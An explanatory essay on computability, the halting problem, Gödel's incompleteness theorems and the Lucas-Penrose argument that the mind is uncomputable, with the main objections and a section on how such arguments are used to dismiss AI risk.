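# Arguments that the mind is uncomputable, and their use in dismissing AI risk

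## What does it mean to say that the mind is uncomputable?

To say that the mind is uncomputable is to say that human thought includes something no computer program could reproduce, however fast the computer or large its memory. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this thesis in 1961 from a theorem of mathematical logic, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. The opposing thesis, mechanism, is that some program could do everything a human mind does. If mechanism is false, it may be impossible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals human ability across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Some writers have concluded from this that warnings about dangerous AI are mistaken. Both sides draw on results from the 1930s about step-by-step procedures, which are exact but narrower than people often think.

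### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm, which logicians also call an effective method, is a procedure that a person could follow without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. If carried out without error, it must produce the result in a finite number of steps. A human being with only paper and pencil must be able to carry it out in principle, and doing so must take no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets these conditions, and so does the truth-table test in logic, which checks whether a formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its letters. The person doing the test lists all the assignments, works out the formula's value for each, and checks whether any value is "false".

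In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced this loose idea with a precise one. He modelled it on a person doing sums, which was then the job of a "computer". A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes: if the square has a stroke, move right; if it is blank, write a stroke and stop. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the rules of any other Turing machine from its tape and carries them out. Modern computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite.

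A problem is computable if some Turing machine with unlimited time and tape can work out the answer, and uncomputable if none can. The digits of π are computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are more real numbers than programs. One can list all possible programs as first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can contain all the real numbers.

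A problem can take too long to solve without being uncomputable. A truth table doubles in length with each new letter, so a formula with ten letters needs 1,024 rows and one with three hundred needs more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. The table would still give the right answer if anyone could finish it. A computable problem is intractable when every method for solving it runs into this kind of growth, so that large cases need more time or memory than anyone could ever have.

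### Why no program can decide whether every program halts

Some programs finish and others run forever, and watching a program run does not always show which it will do. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never stops, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to establish that. The halting problem is to find one program that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish on that input. No such program exists. The usual proof takes only a few steps, and Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set it out in a paragraph of *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*

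1. Suppose that somebody has written the checker. Given any program and any input, it always stops with the correct answer, "halts" or "runs forever".
2. A program is a piece of text, so one program can be the input of another, or of itself.
3. Use the checker to build a new program, Q. Given a program P, Q runs the checker to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text. If the answer is "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Q stops.
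4. Now run Q on its own text. If Q halts on this input, the checker's answer is "halts", so Q loops forever. If Q runs forever, the checker's answer is "runs forever", so Q stops.
5. Both cases are contradictory. Everything in Q apart from the checker is ordinary programming, so the checker cannot exist.

Textbooks credit this proof to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in his 1936 paper. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) proved that several closely related problems are undecidable, including whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, and that no general method can decide which formulas of basic logic are provable. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument for halting in 1952, and Martin Davis used the name "halting problem" in print in 1958. Rice's theorem later extended the limit to every non-trivial question about what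 a program computes.

The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable rules out a single program that is right in all cases. Programs can still settle a great many cases, and the proof gives no reason to think that people can settle all of them. A program has also proved the theorem itself, with Boyer and Moore supplying some definitions and intermediate steps (*A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, 1982).

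### Gödel's two theorems

Lucas's argument starts from a result about formal systems that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems mechanically, so a program could check any supposed proof line by line.

Robinson arithmetic is a small example. Its symbols include 0, +, × and a dash that means "the next number", so that 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2. It has seven axioms, of which two govern addition:

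- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′

We can prove that 1 + 1 = 2 by substituting 0′ for x and 0 for y in the second axiom, which gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. Since 0′ + 0 = 0′ by the first axiom, 0′ + 0′ = 0″. The system can prove every correct sum of particular numbers this way, but it can neither prove nor refute the general law that x + y = y + x. Logicians call a system incomplete when it leaves a statement undecided like this. This gap is easy to fix by adding the principle of induction (if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then all numbers have it). The resulting system, called Peano arithmetic, proves the law.

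Gödel found a kind of incompleteness that no such repair removes. His first theorem is that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor refutable. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Some systems that don't meet the theorem's conditions are complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, these include arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and a standard version of Euclidean geometry. *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) gives the popular version of the theorem, that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete, which omits those conditions.

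The proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, so that "this formula has a proof in the system" becomes a claim of arithmetic, and then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly if G has no proof in the system. Suppose the system proves G. Then a proof exists, and since checking a proof is routine calculation, the system can also prove that G has a proof. That amounts to proving the negation of G, so the system is inconsistent. If the system is consistent, therefore, it does not prove G, and G is true. G is the system's Gödel sentence. (Ruling out a refutation takes slightly more than consistency, or a modified sentence that J. Barkley Rosser found in 1936.)

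The second theorem is that a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that we get this result by carrying out the proof of the first theorem inside the system. The system can then prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove "this system is consistent", it could prove G, but the first theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove G.

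Gödel's reasoning shows only that the Gödel sentence G is true if the system is consistent. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. The system can also prove that G is true if the system is consistent. To know that G is true without that condition, a person has to know from some other source that the system is consistent. Mathematicians often have good grounds for believing this about familiar systems, but it is much less obvious that anyone would have them for a system as complicated as a program equivalent to a human mind.

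Adding G as an axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line, though that system has its own Gödel sentence. So the theorem also doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof.

Gödel's limit and the halting problem are closely related. If a formal system proved only truths and could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it doesn't, a computer could determine whether any given program halts by listing the system's theorems until it reached the one about that program. No computer can do this for every program, so no such system exists.

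### The Church-Turing thesis and the claim about physics

These theorems are about Turing machines and formal systems. Applying them to all algorithms requires the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently. It states that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The evidence for it is strong. Turing argued that a person calculating by rote can take in only a limited number of symbols at once and needs only finitely many states of mind, and that a machine can copy each step. Several quite different definitions of computability from the 1930s also turned out to define exactly the same functions.

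All this is evidence about people working by rote. An effective method by definition needs no insight, so the thesis leaves open whether insight is computable, and what a physical object could do if it were not following an effective method. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram separately proposed versions of a much bolder claim about physical objects. In its usual form, it states that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. People often call this the Church-Turing thesis as well, which has caused confusion. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that the possibility of simulating the brain "follows trivially" from Church's thesis. It doesn't follow from that thesis, but it would follow from the claim about physics, if that claim is true.

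Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish three versions of the physical claim. The modest version is that physical *computers* can compute only what Turing machines can. The bold version is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system. The boldest version adds that a Turing machine could also calculate every physical aspect of a system's behaviour. This is a stronger claim because one can simulate a universal Turing machine perfectly, step by step, and still have no general way to work out whether it will ever stop. Some questions about a system's future can therefore be uncomputable even if the system can be simulated.

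None of the three claims is an established fact. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from computable starting conditions to uncomputable behaviour, but nobody knows whether nature allows those starting conditions. Other theorists have designed a computer that would solve the halting problem by sending its user into a rotating black hole, where gravity's effect on time would let the user receive the result of an endless calculation. Copeland and Shagrir knew of no evidence that even the boldest claim fails in the actual universe, but thought it premature to call it true. Researchers use the physical claim as a working premise. Wolpert (2024) does so in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* to analyse whether our universe could be a computer simulation. This seems reasonable, as long as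 nobody mistakes the premise for something Turing proved.

### Four claims that people run together

"The mind is not a computer" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

It can mean that **the mind computes something uncomputable**. On this view, people can succeed at some task, perhaps recognising mathematical truths, at which every possible program must sometimes fail. Lucas and Penrose hold this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if they are right, nobody can build a computer that perfectly mimics human cognitive abilities.

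It can mean that **no program can model the mind**, that is, reproduce what goes on in a brain. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* treats it as an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need uncomputable functions. But a process can be impossible to simulate without being intelligent. If physical randomness is real, for example, a device that tosses a coin forever produces a sequence that no program can generate. A program might also do everything people do by methods quite unlike the brain's, so a failure to model the brain would not by itself show that people have an ability that computers lack.

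A third meaning is that **copying the mind is intractable**. Someone who holds this can accept that a suitable program exists and still argue that finding or running it would take more time or memory than anyone will ever have. The theorems of Gödel and Turing don't support this claim, because they don't cover how much time or memory a computation takes. Complexity theory, a later branch of computer science, studies how those requirements grow with the size of the problem. According to its "extended" Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can imitate any realistic computing device without a drastic loss of speed, though quantum computers may well be a counterexample.

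And it can mean that **a computer would lack understanding or consciousness**, whatever it did. Searle's position shows how much this differs from the other three meanings. He granted that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain, but denied that running the simulation would be enough for a mind. In 1987 the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird similarly distinguished the view that a program could model consciousness, as programs model the weather, from the view that consciousness is a computation. People can disagree about which view is right and still expect exactly the same behaviour from the machine.

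### The form of the dismissal

Those who warn about AI risk fear that capable AI systems will act against human interests on a large scale and that nobody will be able to stop them. Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across the whole range of intellectual tasks. The argument that the mind's special nature makes such fears groundless has this general form:

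1. The mind has property X.
2. No computer can have X.
3. Danger requires X.
4. So no computer can be dangerous in the way feared.

The reasoning is valid, and the fourth line follows from the second and third alone. The first line gives people a reason to think that X is real and worth having. Most of the philosophical work has been on the first two lines. The third often goes unstated, and what it claims depends heavily on the choice of X. If X is the power to recognise truths that no program can reach, someone has to explain why a machine would need that power to do large-scale harm. If X is consciousness, the third line claims that a machine without experiences cannot plan or act effectively. If the argument is about intractability, the second line changes from a claim about what no computer could ever do to a claim about what nobody will manage to build.

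The argument also works only if X means the same thing throughout, and the meaning of a word like "understanding" can easily shift. A writer may argue that computers lack understanding in the sense of conscious experience, then assume without argument that a dangerous machine would need understanding, now in the sense of competence at predicting and influencing the world.

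## Does Gödel's theorem show that minds can do what no machine can?

The theorems of Gödel and Turing put a limit on every machine, but they are not about people. Anyone who uses them to argue that people differ from machines also has to show that people escape the limit. Turing (1950) made this point eleven years before Lucas published, in a few paragraphs answering the "mathematical objection", one of the reasons people gave for denying that a machine could think.

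He imagined a digital computer with unlimited storage that answers yes-or-no questions. The interrogator describes a machine to it in a standard notation and asks whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If the machine described is related to the computer in a certain simple way, the computer will either answer wrongly or never answer. People who press the objection conclude that machines have a disability that the human intellect lacks.

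Turing replied that proponents of this argument had stated "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect is free of the limits Gödel's theorem places on machines. He conceded that when a machine gives a definite answer to the critical question designed for it, we know the answer is wrong, and that the feeling of superiority this gives us is genuine. But he didn't think the feeling was very important, because people often give wrong answers too, and a person who outdoes one machine has shown superiority only to that machine. For any given machine there might be a cleverer person, and then a machine cleverer than that person.

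### Gödel's either/or

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas and Penrose later did. He presented it in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture at Brown University, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs the reasoning, which relies on the concept of soundness. A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods.

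1. If a formal system is sound, it is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore misses at least one truth.
2. If people can *prove* that a system is sound, they can also prove that it is consistent. They can then prove something that the system cannot, so the system does not contain all of human mathematics.
3. Suppose that some system nevertheless proves exactly what people are able to prove, and that people can only prove truths. By step 2, people cannot prove that this system is sound. By step 1, the system misses some truth, and people must miss it too. No human proof could ever settle it either way.

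So either no formal system captures everything that people can prove, or there are mathematical truths that people could never prove, or both. Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

Step 3 describes a mind that is equivalent to a machine but is, in Gödel's words, "unable to completely understand its own functioning". Such a mind would mistake this inability for a sign that its powers were unlimited. Gödel did not believe that we are in this position. He was convinced that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think he had a proof. He expected one once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

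Gödel also thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. He argued that if no machine matches the mind, the mind's work cannot be reduced to the brain's, because the brain looks like a finite machine. If some truths are beyond all human proof, then people cannot have invented mathematics, because an inventor knows everything about the invention. These inferences are much more doubtful than the disjunction.

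Gödel's disjunction is widely accepted. *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) quotes Leon Horsten and Philip Welch, who reported a consensus in the literature that his argument for it is definitive. The paper disagrees, because a claim about the human mind cannot follow from mathematics alone. This objection has some merit, since the "people" in Gödel's argument have unlimited time and never make mistakes. In Koellner's version they also know every truth of logic, although most of those truths have more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. The proof is about this ideal mathematician, and it is unclear how much we can conclude from it about any actual person.

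### Lucas's argument

Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, claimed to have established the first half of the disjunction. He read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in 1959 and published it two years later. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system.
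2. A machine that models a human mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, because people can, and it must be consistent.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, the corresponding system has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. The machine therefore cannot produce this sentence as true.
4. Anyone who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So a human mind can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
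6. The same goes for any other machine that anybody proposes. Mechanism is therefore false.

Lucas argues that adding a source of randomness to the machine makes no difference. If the random source only chooses between steps that the rules already allow, the allowed steps still form a formal system. If it can choose any step at all, the machine no longer resembles an intelligent being.

Lucas granted that machines might outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and that the question each machine fails on is trivial. But mechanism requires a single machine that can do everything a mind can, so one failure is enough. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first has to name a definite machine, and Lucas then produces its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist improves the machine, Lucas produces the new machine's Gödel sentence. He gave Turing the same answer, that the mechanist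 has to settle on one machine even though there is always a cleverer one.

### How far a machine can follow

We can try the game on Peano arithmetic, whose Gödel sentence we will call G₀. G₀ is a very long statement about numbers, which amounts to the claim that no number is the code of a proof of G₀ from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Feferman points out in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that Peano arithmetic can prove that G₀ is equivalent to a statement of its own consistency, namely that no number is the code of a proof that 0 = 1. So to accept G₀ is to accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

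Suppose we do accept it, and add G₀ as an axiom. The new system has a Gödel sentence of its own, G₁. We add that as well and get a third system, with a Gödel sentence G₂, and so on:

- Peano arithmetic cannot prove G₀.
- Peano arithmetic + G₀ cannot prove G₁.
- Peano arithmetic + G₀ + G₁ cannot prove G₂.

At each step, we take the list of axioms so far, write the sentence that means "there is no proof of this sentence from those axioms", and add it to the list. This takes no insight, so a program can do it too. Lucas foresaw this and called such a program a machine with a "Goedelizing operator". The program prints G₀, G₁, G₂ and every later sentence in the series, so no single sentence in the series distinguishes it from a person.

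The program still has a limit. Everything it will ever produce follows from one system, Peano arithmetic together with the whole infinite series. A finite recipe generates these axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies to the combined system, which has a Gödel sentence that is not in the series. We can call it G_ω, where ω (omega) is the first of the transfinite ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past all the whole numbers. A person who studies the program from outside can write G_ω down. The mechanist can then build a second program that starts with G_ω among its axioms and goes on to G_ω₊₁, G_ω₊₂ and so on, but it too has a Gödel sentence outside its series.

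The mathematician I. J. Good, who had warned in 1965 about machines more intelligent than people, made this reply to Lucas in 1967. In *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) describes the resulting exchange as "a game of catch-as-catch-can in the transfinite ordinals". To take the next step, a player needs a name for the stage reached so far. No algorithm can name all the ordinals, so any fixed program eventually reaches a stage it cannot name. Lucas thought that people could always continue, because when they run out of names they use ingenuity, rather than a rule, to invent new ones. His critics thought this overconfident.

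Turing proved in 1939, as Feferman recounts, that a climb of this kind through the ordinals eventually proves every true statement of the form "this program never halts". No algorithm can make the whole climb, so a mind that could always find the right next step would do something that no program can. Lucas needs to show that people can always find it, but he offered only his confidence that they can. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas had no reason to think he could recognise in general which statements belong to the arithmetic that such a climb generates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that he needed only one truth that the machine could not produce. He is right about a machine that has already been specified, but he needs the general ability to win against every machine.

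Adding a system's Gödel sentence as a new axiom is also riskier than the example suggests. It works there because the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true. Feferman shows how it can fail by first adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. The resulting system is consistent, since Peano arithmetic cannot refute this axiom. But the new system's Gödel sentence implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so adding that sentence produces a contradiction. Penrose had overlooked this possibility. Someone who knows only that a system is consistent can see that its Gödel sentence is true, but cannot safely add it without also knowing that the system is sound.

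### How anyone could know that the machine is consistent

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, that anyone can see that the Gödel sentence is true. But the sentence is guaranteed to be true only if the system is consistent. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection when Lucas first put the argument to him, and published it in 1960. To show that he can do something the machine can't, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent, and he can't learn this from Gödel's theorem.

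Lucas had several answers. One was that an inconsistent machine could not be a model of a mind, because it would assert every statement, and people don't do that. People contradict themselves by mistake, and when they notice, they withdraw something they said. He compared human inconsistencies to a machine's occasional malfunctions.

This is a good description of people, but it wrongly treats every computer as a system of classical logic. In *Penrose Is Wrong*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995) imagined a program that responds to any sentence by printing the sentence together with its negation, except that it correctly answers "False" to "The earth is flat". The program contradicts itself on nearly everything but is still reliable about the shape of the earth. A consistent formal system does describe the program exactly, but that system is about the computer's internal states and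 how one follows another, so its consistency doesn't make the program's remarks about the world consistent. A program could therefore be mostly sensible and sometimes contradictory, as Lucas says people are, without being able to prove everything.

Lucas had considered something similar, a machine that rejects the longer of two proofs whenever they contradict each other. He objected that this would be arbitrary, because someone who accepts a form of argument on one occasion and rejects it on another, only because its conclusion is awkward, is not reasoning properly. That may be so, but mechanism is a thesis about what people do, and they don't always reason properly.

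Lucas next answered that we can prove a system consistent from outside it. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic, using a principle about transfinite ordinals that Peano arithmetic lacks. His proof convinces most mathematicians, but it relies on further principles whose consistency is open to the same question. The logician George Boolos suggested that today's standard set theory may contain a contradiction we haven't noticed, as Gottlob Frege's system did until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it in June 1902. Gentzen's proof also helps Lucas only against Peano arithmetic, which nobody takes for a complete model of the mind. To use the same method on a system that did match the mind, a person would need principles from outside all human reasoning.

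In a 1996 talk, Lucas recast the argument as a two-part examination of the mechanist. He first asks whether the proposed machine is consistent. If the mechanist can't vouch for this, he fails the first part because the machine isn't a serious candidate. If he does vouch for it, he fails the second, because Lucas now knows that the machine is consistent and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true. This is ingenious, but Lucas gets the crucial information from the mechanist, and the machine could draw the same conclusion if the mechanist told it the same thing. Lucas would say that it had then become a different machine, but by that standard Lucas also became a different mind when he learned that the machine was consistent.

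### Machines that we could not recognise as ourselves

Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher of mathematics, argued in 1967 that Lucas's argument might fail before the question of consistency even arises. We can construct a system's Gödel sentence only if we understand how the system works, and a program equivalent to a human mind would presumably be too complicated for anyone to understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the result as another disjunction: either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or any system that does is beyond human comprehension. Gödel had said something close to this in a 1951 lecture that was not published until 1995.

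Lucas answered that he would not have to work alone. When he first presented the paper at Oxford, the philosopher Michael Dummett suggested that all the mathematicians in the world might help him, and computers could translate the program into something more readable. In any case, Lucas argued, if he is a machine, he is a particular machine, and it must be possible in principle to find out which one.

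Neither point quite works. If Lucas needs the world's mathematicians to beat the machine, then the winner is a large team, but the machine was only supposed to be a model of Lucas. And mechanism, the thesis that some program can do what the mind does, can be true even if nobody ever identifies the program. Lucas's game demands more than that thesis does, because the mechanist has to name a machine and vouch for it. If Lucas wins every round, he shows that he is not any machine that people can identify, understand and certify as consistent, but he could still be some other machine.

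Putnam later made the same point in a different way in a review of Penrose's second book. He argued that we can believe mathematicians' methods don't lead to contradictions without knowing that the enormously complicated arithmetical statement expressing this for a particular formalisation of those methods is true. Lucas objected that the two must be connected. They are connected only if the formalisation correctly describes what mathematicians do, which we may never be in a position to know.

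The British philosopher C. H. Whiteley raised a different objection in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, because he is asserting that he can't consistently do so. He therefore can't consistently assert the sentence, which makes it true. Everyone else can assert it consistently. By the standard of premise 5, other people can do something that Lucas cannot, but nobody would conclude that he has a different kind of mind.

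Lucas generally answered objections like this by saying that he had claimed only that minds differ from each machine in one respect, not that they are better in all respects. Whiteley's sentence is also an imperfect parallel to a Gödel sentence, which is a statement of ordinary arithmetic with a definite meaning. Whiteley's depends on a loose idea of what a person can "consistently assert" and is uncomfortably close to "This sentence is false". His example doesn't refute Lucas, but it supports Turing's suspicion that people have limits of the same sort as machines. A person who can't assert one awkward sentence about himself could still have all the abilities that others have.

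### Penrose's first argument

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and stated it more carefully in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He started from the halting problem and applied the argument to the whole community of mathematicians rather than to individuals, as Lucas had.

Suppose that A is a sound procedure for showing that programs run forever. We give it the number of a program and an input, and A halts only if that program never halts on that input. In some cases, A may run forever without settling the question. Giving A the same number twice is a computation with a single number as its input, so it is somewhere in the list of all programs. Call it program k, and give it the input k. If this computation halted, A would have shown that program k never halts on input k. But program k on input k is this very computation, so A would be wrong. The computation therefore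 never halts. We can show this by the argument just given, but A can't, because it would have to halt to do so.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use any "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. Few of his critics disputed this, and it is essentially step 2 of Gödel's reasoning. McDermott called it "a bit anticlimactic", because nobody supposes that mathematicians embody a sound algorithm. Mathematicians make mistakes, so a program that models them should make mistakes too. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

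In his reply to the reviewers, Penrose (1996) accepted that individuals make errors, but said that his argument was about what mathematicians can establish in principle. He argued that because mathematicians can normally find and correct their errors, they seem to have access to an ideal standard of correctness. He added that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too. McDermott had complained that Penrose wanted this standard to be both informal and guaranteed accurate, and couldn't see how it could be both. Penrose answered that a computation could not meet such a standard, and that this was his point. But this supports his argument only if people do meet the standard, and he had no independent grounds for thinking so.

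This leaves Benacerraf's possibility, that mathematicians use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose found this very far-fetched. He argued that an algorithm consists of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would hardly rely on rules that they found dubious when they saw them written down. The philosopher David Chalmers, who found this one of the least convincing parts of the book, pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network. By a theorem of logic, we can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. People could use them reliably without being able to tell by inspecting them that they were valid.

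Penrose had a fallback argument that is relevant to how developers now build AI systems. Even if nobody can understand the finished program, its builders know the procedure that produced it, including the learning method and the training environment. He argued that one could use that procedure to construct a formal system for everything the resulting machines would firmly assert. McDermott doubted that anyone could do this in practice or even in principle. Mathematicians depend on teachers, colleagues and changing interests, so one would have to simulate their whole world. Nobody could then certify that the simulated mathematicians never made a mistake.

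### Penrose's second argument: "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that avoids the need to inspect the program. Most reviewers missed it, to Penrose's surprise. Here "I am F" means that the formal system F contains all the methods of mathematical proof that people could ever use. The mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
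3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But I have just derived it, using only my own methods, which are those of F, and the supposition that I am F. So F′ *can* prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. I could say the same about any other formal system.

F's soundness is supposed to follow from my own, so nobody has to examine F to judge whether it is sound. If the argument works, it rules out even the possibility that neuroscientists will one day discover which program we are. Chalmers thought it avoided the obvious flaws in the earlier versions, but he was tempted to ask why F couldn't reason the same way.

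He located the trouble in step 2, in the assumption that I know that my methods are sound. He showed, crediting discussions with Daryl McCullough, that this assumption leads to a contradiction without any help from F. Take a reasoner who can do arithmetic and simple logic, and who can tell what it believes, where "believes" means "holds with complete certainty". Suppose it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent. By Gödel's method it can construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". It can then reason like this:

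1. Suppose I believed G. Since G amounts to "I do not believe G", I would believe that I don't believe it.
2. I can tell what I believe, so I would also believe that I do believe it. My beliefs would be inconsistent.
3. But I am certain that my beliefs are consistent. So I do not believe G.
4. That is what G states, so G is true, and I now believe it.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The reasoning doesn't depend on the reasoner being a computer, so an immaterial soul that was certain of its own consistency would reach the same contradiction. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the assumption that a formal system captures our reasoning, but Chalmers concluded that the mistake was to assume we are certain of our own consistency. Perhaps our reasoning is sound, but we can't be completely certain that it is.

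Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if we restrict what it covers. His argument needs only statements of the form "this computation never halts", and Chalmers's G is not one of them. An oracle that asserted all the true statements of that form, and nothing else, could trust its own assertions without contradiction. Penrose compared the restriction to the one in set theory, where mathematicians can reason safely about sets of sets but not about the set of all sets.

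This blocks Chalmers's derivation as it stands. It is less clear whether it saves the "I am F" argument, which has to reason with the statements "I am F" and "my methods are sound", neither of which is about computations that never halt. Koellner notes that Penrose's second argument requires a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, and that the principles for such a notion are much more delicate than those for ordinary truth. Gödel wanted the paradoxes in this area resolved before anyone claimed a proof.

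Even if the contradiction is genuine, it refutes only the combination of three claims: that F captures my methods, that they are sound, and that I know this with mathematical certainty. A mechanist can give up the last one. Penrose thought this absurd, on the grounds that the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. But people can trust a method on good evidence without a proof that it never fails, as mathematicians did for centuries before anyone tried to prove their methods consistent.

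McDermott argued much the same against Penrose, that believing a certain program underlies your thinking gives you no reason to believe that the program is always right. Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* includes a dialogue in which a robot mathematician follows the argument, refuses to doubt its own infallibility and goes mad. McDermott suggested that the robot could more easily have admitted that it must very occasionally make mistakes.

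Feferman, a leading logician, found a series of technical errors in the book's account of Gödel's theorems. Penrose accepted the corrections, but neither of them thought that the errors decided the matter. Like Penrose, Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought the Gödelian argument did nothing to support this opinion. His own reason was that mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration, for which he thought there were no general rules, rather than by working mechanically through all the possible proofs. AI systems that find proofs of their own give some reason to doubt this claim about how people discover proofs, but no reason to doubt Gödel's theorem. Penrose stayed convinced, and looked for a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate.

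### What most logicians accept, and what is left

Most logicians reject the Gödelian argument. Holub (2020) collects some of the verdicts. Putnam called it a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple". Stewart Shapiro concluded that nobody has stated a version of mechanism that is both plausible and precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to refute it.

In a later retrospective, Lucas took encouragement from how widely his many critics disagreed about where his argument failed. They did disagree in detail, but Putnam, Benacerraf and Chalmers all deny some form of the same assumption, that a person could know that a system equivalent to their own mind is consistent.

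Another result counts against the argument without depending on where its mistake lies. Koellner describes a formal theory of arithmetic, truth and what an ideal human mind can prove. Its axioms deliberately favor Lucas by assuming that the ideal mind knows every truth of logic, draws every consequence of what it knows, proves only truths, and knows what it has proved. The theory proves Gödel's disjunction, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that it cannot prove the first half, that no machine matches the mind. The axioms seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, so a better-worded version of their argument is unlikely to succeed. Somebody would have to add and defend a new assumption about the mind. The theory doesn't cover Penrose's second argument, because that argument uses a stronger notion of truth.

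The disjunction and a conditional remain. If some sound program captures everything that people can prove, then people cannot prove that the program is sound, and there are mathematical truths they can never prove. This is a substantial conclusion about self-knowledge, but it gives people no advantage over machines, because a sound machine that could follow Gödel's reasoning would face the same limits with respect to its own program.

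Lucas did not think his argument ruled out building an artificial mind. Turing had suggested that machines above a certain level of complexity might begin to have ideas of their own, as a nuclear pile above a certain size sustains a reaction. Lucas accepted that this might happen, but he would not have called the result a machine, because by "machine" he meant something whose behaviour we can understand from its parts. He wrote that there would then be two ways of bringing new minds into the world, having children and constructing "very, very complicated systems of, say, valves and relays".

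## Could the brain depend on physics that no computer can simulate?

Lucas could leave physics out of his argument. In his 1996 talk, he distinguished explaining natural events by their regularities from explaining people's actions by their reasons, and he thought the mind needed the second kind of explanation. Penrose, however, believes that the brain's physical activity produces the mind, so his argument requires that activity to depend on physics that no computer can simulate.

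*On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* (2001) sets out the problem. Current theories of microscopic physics are computational, and they appear to underlie all of chemistry and biology. A big enough computer could therefore simulate any organism, including a mathematician, and the simulated mathematician would prove whatever the real one proves. If people can recognise truths that no program can, as Penrose takes the Gödelian argument to show, something in the brain must follow laws that no computer can simulate.

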